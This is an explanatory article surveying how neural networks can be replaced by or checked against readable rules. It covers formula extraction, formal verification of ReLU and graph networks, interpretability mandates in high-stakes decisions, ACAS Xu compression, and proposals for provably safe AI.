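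They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force across thousands of solar systems, and used PySR to search for the formula behind its predictions. On five samples of solar systems, PySR found five different formulas. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

This formula includes neither the distance nor the second mass. Since cos(cos(x)) always lies between 0.54 and 1, the force would vary by less than a factor of two between planets. In the simulations, a planet's typical distance from its sun ranged from 0.3 to 42 times the Earth's, so under Newton's law distance alone should change the force by a factor of nearly 20,000. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities predicted the forces well, and PySR recovered Newton's law from its predictions, so the task was feasible.

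The good orbit predictions were misleading because one can predict an orbit without knowing the force. The simulations ignored the planets' pull on each other, so every orbit was an ellipse. A model can predict the next point by continuing the ellipse, as Johannes Kepler could decades before Newton. Kepler's method predicts the same positions as Newton's but doesn't give the force.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found signs of both methods in transformers trained on simpler orbits. They tested whether weighted sums of the activations could give the force or the dimensions of the ellipse. When a transformer received only the last two positions, these sums gave the force almost perfectly (R² of 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). With 100 positions, they gave the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. The transformers with the longer history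 also predicted orbits more accurately, so a developer who selected for accuracy would have passed over the more Newtonian ones. Finding a quantity in the activations doesn't show that the transformer uses it to make predictions.

Liu and colleagues also identified a likely cause of the original failure. Vafa's transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 symbols, with no indication of which symbols stood for neighboring positions, and it had learned their order only roughly. Without accurate positions, it could hardly calculate distances or the forces that depend on them. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about transformers in general.

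### When the rule is right and the model is wrong

In the orbit experiment, the explicit law was right and the network failed on the new task. Something similar can happen with rules distilled from a network. In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) trained small networks on three clinical datasets, using only patients whose measurements fell in the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the data. They then used an evolutionary search to find sets of if-then rules that matched the networks' predictions, and tested the networks and the rules on typical patients and on the unusual ones left out of training. The table shows the accuracies for the 80% split.

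| Dataset | Typical patients: network | Typical patients: rules | Unusual patients: network | Unusual patients: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.759 | 0.909 |
| Heart disease | 0.888 | 0.900 | 0.777 | 0.829 |
| Diabetes | 0.749 | 0.720 | 0.692 | 0.700 |

Across the three splits, the networks were more accurate on typical patients in eight of nine comparisons, by two percentage points on average. On unusual patients, the rules were more accurate in seven of nine, by five points on average.

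For the unusual breast-cancer patients in the table, the accuracies of the rules and the network differ by 15 points, so the two must have disagreed on at least 15% of cases. A fidelity test would count all these disagreements against the rules, even though the rules were right more often than the network when they disagreed.

Most of the advantage came from the simple form of the rules. Kodavanti and colleagues also evolved rules directly from the patients' diagnoses, without using the network, and these beat the network on unusual patients too, by about three points on average. The rule sets in the table averaged about 40 to 130 conditions, but a version of the search that penalized length got similar accuracy with 1 to 14.

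The team also distilled rules from the network's answers to random combinations of measurements instead of real patients. These rules were less accurate on typical patients in all nine comparisons, by four points on average. Many random combinations are unlike any real patient, and the network has learned nothing reliable about them. A fidelity test on such inputs has the same weakness, because a rule can score well by matching answers that are close to arbitrary.

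### Searching for a counterexample

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. If D is the set of inputs that matter, the claim to prove is

for every x in D: rule(x) = model(x)

A solver is a program that can search for a counterexample, an x in D for which the rule and the model give different answers. If it proves that none exists, the two are equivalent on D.

When D is small, one can simply try everything. The network that adds numbers modulo 113 has only 12,769 possible inputs, so running all of them amounts to a proof. For larger domains, solvers deal with whole regions of inputs at once. Consider an invented network that makes a decision based only on a person's age, x:

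h₁ = max(0, x − 20)

h₂ = max(0, x − 30)

answer yes if h₁ − 1.2 h₂ > 5

Units of the form max(0, …), called ReLUs, are common in neural networks. Does this network agree with the rule "yes if older than 25" for everyone from 18 to 70? Each ReLU is either off, with an output of zero, or on. Once the solver has fixed which are on, only linear inequalities remain:

- Up to age 20, both are off, and the network and the rule both answer no.
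- From 20 to 30, only h₁ is on. The network answers yes if x − 20 > 5, which is the same as the rule.
- Above 30, both are on, and h₁ − 1.2 h₂ equals 16 − 0.2x. This is greater than 5 only below age 55.

The solver therefore finds a counterexample such as age 60, for which the network outputs no and the rule outputs yes. If D ended at 50, the network and the rule would be equivalent on D. Someone who tested both on 10,000 people aged 18 to 50 would not have found a disagreement.

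Two ReLUs have at most four combinations of on and off, but 300 can have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Solvers can sometimes skip most of these, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, though its solver still handled some networks with 300 ReLUs from an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

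The problem is hard because ReLUs can act as logic gates. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then max(0, a + b − 1) computes "a and b", and 1 − a computes "not a". With enough of these units, a network can represent any logical formula. The network then matches the rule "always answer no" exactly when no combination of inputs makes the formula true. Deciding whether such a combination exists is the standard NP-complete problem, so checking agreement can be intractable even for a rule this simple.

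Decision trees such as VIPER's are easier to check because they have only one case per leaf. But proving that a tree agrees with the network it was extracted from still requires reasoning about the network.

### A proof for graphs of any size

Hara and Watanabe (2026), in *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, proved equivalence for small networks that learn relations in family trees and graphs of any size. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by arrows. The relations include who is whose uncle and which points one can reach within four arrows. The same network, with up to 12 hidden units, processes each person or point. It receives facts about that person and summaries of the others, such as whether any of them is the person's father. The weights are the same for ten people or ten thousand, so a proof about the weights can cover every size.

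The check has two steps:

1. Extract a logical formula from the network and prove that the network computes it on every input in the domain.
2. Prove that the formula is equivalent to the target, the rule that the network was supposed to learn.

The software first divides the possible inputs into logical cases. For each case, it calculates an interval for each number in the computation that is guaranteed to contain that number. The network outputs yes if its final value is zero or more, so the output for a case is certain if the final interval lies entirely on one side of zero. The formula lists the cases in which the output is yes.

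One network learned to tell whether a person has a father in the family tree. There are two cases. The summary of the other people is 0 if none of them is the father and about 0.482 if one is. From this number, the network computes four intermediate values and keeps only their signs, s₁ to s₄, each +1 or −1. Its final value, with rounded weights, is

2.32 s₁ + 2.32 s₂ − 4.79 s₃ − 7.13 s₄ − 1.16

For someone with no father in the tree, all four signs are +1, and the final value lies between −8.4355 and −8.4354. For someone with a father, s₃ and s₄ are −1, and the final value lies between 15.3924 and 15.3925. The extracted formula is therefore "there is a y who is the father of x", which is also the target.

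Both final values are far from zero, but in the case without a father, the intermediate value that determines s₃ is only about 0.0047. If it were slightly negative, the final value would be about 1.1, and the network would wrongly answer yes. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic. Ordinary rounding errors are much smaller than 0.0047, but Hara and Watanabe haven't proved that rounding never changes an answer.

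The second step has to cover infinitely many graphs. Suppose that in some huge graph the extracted formula is true of a point and the target is false of it. A few points and arrows make the formula true, so it stays true if we delete everything else. The target stays false, because it requires certain arrows to exist and deleting arrows can't create any. So if there is a counterexample of any size, there is one with no more points than the formula has variables, and the software can check all of those. For "x has an arrow to a red point y", there are at most six, because x and y can be the same point, which is red or not, or two different points, each red or not. The software then repeats the check with the formula and the target swapped.

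This reasoning doesn't work for a formula that requires an arrow to be absent, since deleting arrows could make it true. The software often gives no verdict on such formulas.

The main experiment had ten tasks with ten attempts each, and the software verified 74 of the 100 networks. It found counterexamples for 13, and its results for the other 13 were inconclusive. On four auxiliary tasks, it verified 22 of 40 networks.

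On the task of deciding which points one can reach by following at most six arrows, test accuracy was a poor guide to whether a network was equivalent to the target. The ten networks averaged 97.6% accuracy, but only two were equivalent. On graphs with 500 points the average was 100%, but every correct answer in that test was yes, so a network that always output yes would have scored 100% too.

Two networks that counted outgoing arrows made no errors on the test data. The software reached no verdict on them, but the extracted formulas showed that each network also required a point somewhere in the graph that wasn't red. Both fail on graphs in which every point is red. Random testing would almost certainly have missed this mistake, because each point in the test data had a 25% chance of being red, and even among the smallest graphs, with ten points, only about one in a million would be all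 red.

Hara and Watanabe knew the target in advance, and the software used it to decide when to accept a network, so their proofs confirm known rules instead of discovering new ones. The first step doesn't need a target and could produce a formula for a network whose rule nobody knows, but only if the network is similarly small and structured. Hara and Watanabe pruned connections and adjusted the training to make extraction easier.

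One can also check general properties instead of the full target, for example that adding an arrow never turns a yes into a no. In 20 runs that used feedback from these weaker checks, the software accepted all 20 networks, but 12 of them computed the wrong rule.

Some restrictions on the networks are unavoidable. Sälzer and Lange (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* that for some less restricted graph networks, no algorithm can answer every question about their behavior on graphs of all sizes.

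### Shorter proofs from a known mechanism

For ordinary networks, knowing the mechanism can make a proof much shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can run them all to find the exact accuracy. With ten numbers there are about 10¹⁸ inputs, too many to run in practice.

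These transformers give most of their attention to the largest number and copy it to the output. A proof can use this by first measuring how strongly the attention layer favors each number over each smaller one, which takes only about 2,000 comparisons. The next step is to calculate whether the smaller numbers could, in the worst case, receive enough attention to change the answer. Any input where this can't be ruled out counts as an error, so the result is a guaranteed minimum accuracy, usually below the true accuracy. Because the correct answer is always the largest number, this is also a guaranteed minimum fidelity to the rule "pick the largest".

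Gross and colleagues constructed 102 proof strategies of different lengths. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees and seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism. Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more accurate account of the mechanism gave stronger guarantees. A proof can therefore test an explanation, since a wrong or incomplete one is unlikely to lead to a short proof with a strong guarantee. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to modular addition in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*. They found a way to bound the MLP layer's error without checking every pair of inputs.

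The main obstacle to a short proof is the part of the network that doesn't fit the mechanism. Trained weights contain many small irregularities, which mostly cancel out when the network runs. A short proof can't cover them one by one, so it has to allow for the worst case, in which they all push the output toward the wrong answer. These allowances add up across the steps of the computation, and in a network with many layers they can become so large that the proof guarantees nothing useful.

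## When should the rule replace the model?

Even when a rule predicts as well as a model, or provably always agrees with it, someone still has to decide which to use. For high-stakes decisions such as bail and medical treatment, Rudin proposes that nobody be allowed to deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A company selling a black box would be accountable if such a model existed. She expects this mandate to end the sale of secret recidivism scores, and possibly of secret credit scores. Her milder proposal would only require organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task.

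The strict version of the mandate depends on what counts as equal performance. IBM's two rules for home-equity loans came within about two percentage points of the best model's accuracy but were much worse at ranking borrowers. A regulator would therefore have to choose a performance measure and an acceptable margin before enforcing the strict version. The milder version is easier to enforce because it only requires a published comparison.

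Rudin also argues that complicated scores go wrong more often in use. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries contains at least one error 73% of the time (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3% for a rule's three inputs. For COMPAS, the chance that an error affects a risk score is probably lower than 73%, since many entries don't affect the scores, but even 26 entries would contain an error 23% of the time. People can also see what a readable rule leaves out. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and a judge who doesn't know this can't allow for it.

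### Objections to the mandate

Some medical ethicists think measured reliability should come first. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a plausible theory about how breast cancer returns, until trials showed that the theory was false. These ethicists think regulators should test a model thoroughly, as they would a drug, and approve it only for the use they tested. Choosing a less accurate model because people can read it would mean missing some diagnoses.

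This argument matters when the readable model is less accurate. It isn't really an objection to Rudin's mandate, which applies only when the readable model is equally accurate. Even when it is less accurate, patients' health depends on what doctors do with a prediction, and doctors may make better use of a slightly less accurate model that they understand. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* similarly argues that even an approximate explanation of a black box can make clinicians more accurate when they work with it. The best way to find out which effect is larger is a trial that compares patients' outcomes with each tool.

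Another objection is that nobody will develop models they can't profit from. A company that charges for each prediction has little to sell once its customers can apply a three-line rule themselves. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and then publishing the model, though that wouldn't pay for refitting the rule as the population changes. She also thinks secrecy makes vendors careless, since they profit from a model without suffering the consequences of its mistakes. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google used a proprietary model from BreezoMeter that rated the air as good when several other models rated it as dangerous.

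Good rules also take more work to build, because someone has to prepare meaningful features and solve a harder optimization problem. Rudin replies that in a high-stakes setting analysts' time costs less than a flawed model, and that the work can improve the data. In her New York manhole project, the power company's engineers could read the logistic regression. Rudin reports that their comments helped her team correct the data and refine the problem, which improved accuracy, though the corrected data might have helped a black box too.

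The case for keeping a score secret to prevent gaming is weaker when the score's inputs affect the outcome than when they merely correlate with it. Rudin argues that a well-designed score should reward real improvement, so that someone who "games" a credit score by paying bills on time becomes a better risk. But an applicant might also gain points by opening an account they don't need, without becoming any more likely to repay. The problem hardly arises for age and past convictions because people can't change them.

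The last objection is that black boxes find patterns nobody would think to look for. Rudin replies that a readable model may also be able to use a pattern strong enough to improve a black box's predictions. That is often true, but in TabArena's coupon task the additive model scored well below the best network.

### The asthma rule

A readable model can also show that neither the rule nor the black box is fit to use as it stands. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

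Another method in the project learned if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but one of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors on the project thought this was probably a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

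The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned that asthma lowered risk. They could have corrected this, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they worried about similar patterns they hadn't noticed. If pregnant women also received more intensive care, a network might recommend sending them home too. The team therefore chose logistic regression, despite its lower accuracy. It had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could correct that by changing one visible weight.

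No test of accuracy or fidelity would have caught this mistake. The pattern was real in both the training and test data, and if the networks had learned it, a rule that included it would have matched them better than one that didn't. Even proving the rule equivalent to a network would only have shown that both had the same fault. The mistake arose because the records showed who died after treatment, while the hospital needed to know who would die without it.

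Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with some pairwise terms to the records of 14,199 patients from the same project. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.849 for the best black box they tried and 0.843 for logistic regression, so using a readable model no longer meant losing accuracy. Asthma again seemed to lower risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain did too, and the researchers suspected the same cause.

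An expert can set such a term to zero or redraw its curve. This is safer than deleting the input and refitting, because refitting could shift part of asthma's effect onto other inputs that correlate with it. But if most asthmatic patients in the records received intensive care, the data can't show how high their risk would have been without it. The expert has to supply that figure, and the corrected model may look less accurate on the old records, in which asthmatic patients died less often.

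Critics of the usual lesson point out that the original prediction was correct for a different question. If a hospital wants to know who is likely to die despite standard care, asthmatic patients belong in a lower-risk group. Restricting each model to the use it was validated for would also have prevented the mistake. But someone has to notice that the intended use differs from the validated one, and in this project people noticed because they could read a rule.

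### Do people catch more mistakes with a readable model?

The doctors judged the asthma rule at a meeting, with time to think about it. Someone who uses a model case by case may be less likely to notice its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018).

Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some saw its formula and others only its predictions, and the model used either two features or eight. For the apartments in the main comparisons, all versions predicted the same rounded price, so any difference in participants' behavior came from how the researchers presented the model.

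People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box. Both groups would have done better on ordinary apartments by accepting the model's price.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the apartment much too high. People who saw the formula could have spotted the problem from it, yet they stayed closer to the wrong price than people who saw a black box. The result was the same in a second experiment with prices a tenth as high.

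Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people too much to look at. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than those who saw it in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointed out the unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula nearly disappeared. An organization that relies on staff to catch mistakes can ask them for an independent judgment before showing them the model, and can flag unusual cases.

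*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports a better result for transparency, with experts instead of laypeople. In two randomized experiments, factory workers checked images for defective products and radiologists checked them for lung lesions. Both groups did better with explainable AI than with an unexplained AI score. An explanation can help people see something in an image that they might have missed, so the result doesn't contradict the apartment experiments. Together, the studies suggest that the benefit of a readable model depends heavily on the task and on how people see the model, and that organizations should measure the benefit instead of assuming it.

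### Collision avoidance: from table to network and back

Engineers replaced an explicit rule with neural networks in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The rule was a table that scored five instructions: no action, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. It listed a score for each instruction under every combination of seven quantities, such as the distance to the other aircraft, both speeds and the previous instruction. The system gives the instruction with the best score.

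*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a table of instructions that covered 120 million situations. It took up over 2 GB, even after engineers had shrunk it by a factor of 180. A replacement had to be smaller than about 120 MB to run on older aircraft computers, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Decision trees of up to 100 MB gave a different instruction from the table in more than 6% of situations. A neural network took up only 2.4 MB.

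Julian and colleagues trained the network with an extra penalty for errors that could change which instruction scored best. This raised its agreement with the table on turns from 72–74% to 90–94%. In simulated encounters, the network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency. The researchers attribute this to the network's smooth output, which avoids the artifacts of interpolating between the table's entries.

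However, the smaller system came without a guarantee. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) points out that a version with 45 networks had no proof that the aircraft would avoid a collision from every starting position. These networks became a standard test for verification software such as Reluplex, and researchers still use them, for example in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026).

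*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 networks with the original tables. The networks agreed with the tables 92% to 99% of the time when the tables called for no action, but only 57% to 70% when the tables called for a turn. An overall average would hide this weakness, because most situations call for no action.

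The team also found a way to shrink the tables from 4.7 GB to about 12 MB while keeping the same instruction for every listed situation. They used binary decision diagrams, which are like decision trees that store identical branches only once. Neighboring situations usually call for the same instruction, so many branches are identical. On a desktop computer, the diagrams took an average of 0.5 microseconds per decision, compared with 1.6 for the networks. This removes much of the original reason for using networks. But the diagrams can't yet handle encounters with several aircraft, because the system has to combine scores in those encounters and the diagrams don't store scores.

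These diagrams amount to about 1.5 million lines of code, too many for anyone to read as a rule, but a computer can check them easily. To test a property, the software looks for any situation that meets the property's conditions but gets a forbidden instruction. Boniol and colleagues checked ten properties that other researchers had proposed for the networks, and four failed on at least one of the five tables. Reluplex had verified several of those four on some of the networks.

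A proof that a network has some property doesn't show that the table it imitates has it too. If the table violates the property, either one could be wrong, so it is unclear which the engineers should correct. Matching the table exactly would guarantee safe behavior only if the table were safe.

### Combining the rule and the model

An organization can also combine the two, as Christensen, Stefani and colleagues do in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026). They run the network on every entry in the table and store the entries it gets wrong. In flight, the system checks this list first and uses the network only if the situation isn't on it. The combination matches the table at every entry even if the network is poor, but a poorer network needs a longer list.

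In tests on two simplified systems, the networks matched 99.65% of the table entries for horizontal maneuvers, and the whole system took up about 5 MB. For vertical maneuvers, the networks matched 97.77% of a much larger table. That left roughly 800,000 exceptions, which took up more than 99% of the system's 234 MB. The guarantee covers only the situations in the table, and the system treats any other situation like the nearest one in the table.

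A second approach is to use a rule for clear cases and pass the rest to a model or a person. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, tried this with donated kidneys. American organ agencies normally offer a kidney to patients in a fixed order. Some kidneys deteriorate before anyone accepts them, and agencies can place them faster by going out of order, which is unfair to the patients they skip. The researchers predicted whether a kidney would be accepted within the first 100 offers. They treated failing to speed up a hard-to-place kidney as twice as bad as skipping patients unnecessarily. Under that weighting, keeping to the normal order is best when the chance of early acceptance is at least two thirds.

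One system used a decision tree and 80 rules from a random forest. Each could recommend an action only if its 99% confidence interval lay entirely above or entirely below two thirds. The system followed a recommendation from either one unless the other contradicted it. This settled 93.5% of 21,574 test cases, and XGBoost decided the rest as a stand-in for human review.

The average cost of a decision was 9.1% higher than if XGBoost had decided every case. About two thirds of the increase came from the 14% of cases in which only the tree or only the forest rules made a recommendation. If XGBoost had decided those too, the rules would still have decided 79% of cases, and the increase would have been about 3%. The best cases to hand over to XGBoost therefore included some that the rules had decided.

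Because the system's recommendations came from 113 rules, an AI agent could review the rules instead of thousands of separate decisions. It compared them with the medical literature and recommended keeping 62, referring 43 to doctors and considering the opposite action for eight. Six of those eight concerned donors with signs of acute kidney injury. Patients and their doctors had often refused kidneys from such donors, but recent studies suggest that many of these kidneys work well. As with asthma, the rules described past practice correctly, and the question was whether to continue it. This was only a trial of the method, and doctors would have to check the agent's recommendations.

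A third approach is to use the model to find a better rule, and then retire the model. Distillation does this automatically, but analysts can also study the cases where the rule and the model disagree and look for something the rule is missing. Finally, an organization can run both and have people decide the cases where they disagree. That makes sense only if people decide these cases better than the model does. In the apartment experiments, people's adjustments usually made the model's predictions worse.

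### A procedure for deciding

The evidence suggests asking these questions in order:

1. **Which kind of match does the decision require?** An accuracy match is enough if the rule will simply replace the model, but relying on the model's safety record also takes fidelity.
2. **Has someone shown that match on the right measure and population?** The ACAS Xu networks agreed with the tables on most situations but not on those that called for a turn.
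3. **What does the remaining gap cost?** A difference in AUC has to become a number of defaults, missed diagnoses or collisions before anyone can weigh it.
4. **What are inspection and proof worth?** They can reveal faults, simplify validation and help meet legal duties to give reasons. They are worth little if nobody reads the rule or the property isn't the one that matters.
5. **How does each option fail when conditions change?** Good results on last year's data may not last, and some failures are easier to notice and repair than others.

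In this invented example, a lender uses a black-box model and is considering replacing it with a scorecard. It tests both on 100,000 past loans that it didn't use to fit either one. Of these loans, 8,000 ended in default. The model and the scorecard would each approve the 80,000 loans it ranks safest.

| Decision | Loans | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 75,000 | 2,800 |
| Only the model approves | 5,000 | 400 |
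| Only the scorecard approves | 5,000 | 600 |
| Both refuse | 15,000 | 4,200 |

The scorecard agrees with the model on 90% of loans. Because the scorecard would replace the model, this agreement matters less than how many of the loans each approves end in default. There were 3,200 defaults among the loans the model approved and 3,400 among those the scorecard approved. These figures come from people who had already passed an earlier screening, so they may not apply to all applicants.

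A repaid loan earns the lender $500, and a default costs it $5,000. Each additional default therefore costs $5,500, and 200 of them cost $1.1 million. The standard error of the difference is about 30 defaults, so the true cost is probably between $0.8 million and $1.4 million.

The model costs $700,000 a year to license, validate and explain to rejected applicants, while the scorecard costs $100,000. That reduces the model's advantage to $500,000. If a serious hidden fault would cost $5 million, switching to the scorecard pays only if it lowers the annual chance of one by more than ten percentage points. The lender can't know the exact reduction, but it can judge whether ten points is plausible.

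Reading the scorecard helps with that judgment. The lender notices that it gives borrowers points for having once had a hardship plan, as if that made them safer. Fewer of these borrowers defaulted because the lender had lowered their payments, much as intensive care had protected the asthmatic patients. New loans won't come with lower payments, so the points are wrong. The model has probably learned the same pattern, and the lender should correct both before comparing them again. For simplicity, we assume the correction leaves the totals unchanged.

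The next table compares five options, each approving 80,000 loans. It assumes that giving the model the 15,000 hardest cases would prevent 160 of the scorecard's 200 extra defaults, and that adding one pattern found with the model's help would prevent 120 of the 200. It also assumes that reviewing a disagreement costs $40 and that reviewers do no better than chance.

| Option | Defaults | Running costs | Profit after running costs |
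|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 3,200 | $0.70 million | $21.70 million |
| Scorecard alone | 3,400 | $0.10 million | $21.20 million |
| Scorecard, with the model for hard cases | 3,240 | $0.80 million | $21.38 million |
| Both, with people reviewing disagreements | 3,300 | $1.20 million | $20.65 million |
| Scorecard with the added pattern | 3,280 | $0.10 million | $21.86 million |

The improved scorecard comes out ahead only because of the assumption about the added pattern. The pattern has to remove at least 91 of the 200 extra defaults for the scorecard to beat the model. Review could also come out ahead, but the reviewers would have to choose 5,000 of the 10,000 disputed loans with fewer than about 310 defaults among them. The model's choices from the same 10,000 loans include 400 defaults.

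These figures describe normal years. Suppose the lender also tests on loans from a recession and finds that the original scorecard leads to 50 fewer defaults than the model. If one year in five is a recession year, the model's average advantage falls from 200 defaults a year to 150, or $825,000. Subtracting the scorecard's $600,000 saving in running costs leaves $225,000, so the scorecard is worth choosing if it lowers the yearly chance of the $5 million fault by more than 4.5 percentage points.

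In a recession, more applicants would fall near the cutoff, so under the combined options the model would decide more cases, and reviewers might face more disagreements than they could handle. If the government let borrowers suspend payments, missed payments would stop appearing in the records. The lender could see at once which points on the scorecard had lost their meaning and refit them, whereas with the black box it might first notice the problem when defaults rose. But the scorecard would keep awarding the wrong points until someone at the lender checked it.

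## Does this offer a way to verify frontier AI systems?

A lender can read an entire scorecard, and Hara and Watanabe's software can check a network with 12 hidden units on graphs of every size. Frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, are vastly larger. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) points out that methods for proving properties of trained transformers still work only on small ones. Researchers have therefore looked for alternatives to direct proof. Some replace parts of a large model with formulas, some want to extract what it has learned as code that someone can prove correct, and some have the model write such code itself.

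### Formulas in place of layers

Tan and colleagues used SymTorch, the software that had recovered force laws from small networks, to try replacing parts of a language model. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, has 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers, each with an attention part and an MLP. For every token (a word or piece of a word), the MLP takes in 1,536 numbers, expands them to 8,960 and returns 1,536. Each MLP has about 41 million weights.

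PySR can't search for formulas with 1,536 inputs, so the team first compressed the activations with principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which they vary most. This left each MLP with 32 inputs and eight outputs. PySR fitted one formula to each output, using 6,000 samples. The team then replaced the MLPs with the formulas, starting with the layers where this did the least damage.

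The team measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty as the model's predictions. The original model's perplexity was 10.79 on test text from Wikipedia. The table shows how much perplexity rose with the formulas and in two comparisons. One comparison kept the original MLPs but put their inputs and outputs through the same compression. The other deleted the MLPs.

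| MLPs affected | Rise with formulas | Rise with compression only | Rise with MLPs deleted | Speed gained with formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 2.25 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.82 | 9.8% |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 | 18.7% |

For up to three layers, compression accounts for nearly all of the damage. From four layers on, compression alone does more damage than the formulas do. Even so, the formulas preserve only about a fifth of what a single MLP contributed, since deleting the MLP raises perplexity by 0.57 and replacing it raises perplexity by 0.44. With seven layers, they preserve about 30%.

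Tan and colleagues report that, with one to seven layers replaced, no open model of similar size is both faster and better at prediction. Their figures support this only up to four layers. With five replaced, the modified model has a perplexity of 14.21 and processes 5,302 tokens a second, while Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has the same perplexity and processes 6,048. The comparison is rough, because perplexities aren't strictly comparable between models that divide text into different tokens.

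The model gets faster because eight short formulas and two small compression steps take far less arithmetic than 41 million weights. This doesn't require anyone to understand the formulas, which would be hard because each input is a mixture of 1,536 activations with no known meaning. A reader can follow the arithmetic without learning what it represents. Even with seven MLPs replaced, the other 21 and all the attention parts are unchanged. There is also no precise specification of what a layer is supposed to do, so there is nothing to prove. And because the formulas change the model's predictions, a proof about the modified model wouldn't apply to the original.

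In *BlockCert*, Andric (2025) tried to provide guarantees for a language model one block at a time. The software copies each block and issues a certificate that records how much the copy's outputs differ from the original's. But the copies have the same weights as the originals, so they are no easier to understand, and the certificates cover only the prompts that Andric tested, which number just two for one GPT-2 certificate.

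Andric also proved a theorem about how errors in the blocks add up:

total error ≤ ε₁L₂L₃…Lₙ + ε₂L₃…Lₙ + … + εₙ

Here εᵢ is the largest possible error in block i, and Lᵢ is the most block i can magnify a difference between two inputs. Suppose a model has 22 blocks, each with an error of at most 0.001. If no block magnifies differences, the total error is at most 0.022. If every block can double them, the limit is about 4,200, which is too large to be useful. Andric acknowledges that nobody can yet prove that the blocks of real language models don't magnify differences. The theorem also needs error limits that hold for every input, but the certificates measure errors on only a few inputs.

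### Extracting code that carries a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed replacing the whole network. They want powerful AI to run only as proof-carrying code, which is software with a computer-checkable proof that it meets a specification. Special hardware would block anything else. They expect this software will usually not be a neural network, because networks are too messy to verify. They argue that networks are superior only at learning, because training can improve a network a little at a time by adjusting its weights, whereas a search through all possible programs has no such guidance. In their view, once training has found a good algorithm, ordinary code could run it just as efficiently.

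Their plan has four steps:

1. **Discover the algorithm.** Training a network does this, and learned models already translated and held conversations better than any hand-written program in 2023.
2. **Write the specification.** Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of this step, with AI helping them to notice missing requirements.
3. **Produce code that meets the specification.** A language model can write the code, or interpretability tools can extract it from a trained network.
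4. **Prove that the code meets the specification.** An AI system can search for the proof, and a simple program can check it.

Extracted programs have been proved correct only for very simple tasks. Tegmark's example in his talk *Provably Safe AI* was the binary addition program that MIPS had extracted. Michaud and colleagues proved it correct by hand in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and list automating that step as future work. It helped that the specification was easy to write, since everyone knows what addition is.

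Huang and colleagues, who translated small transformers into short programs, think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program because its training text is too varied. They consider it more plausible that language models contain small programs for particular tasks, such as the induction heads that copy earlier text.

Another approach is to restrict a transformer from the start so that its computation converts directly into Python. This makes mistakes easier to find but doesn't prevent them. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) describes a program that correctly counted seven occurrences of a symbol but couldn't output "seven" because that wasn't among its possible answers. Accuracy can also fall during training, as the gradual choices that make learning easy become the yes-or-no choices that code requires.

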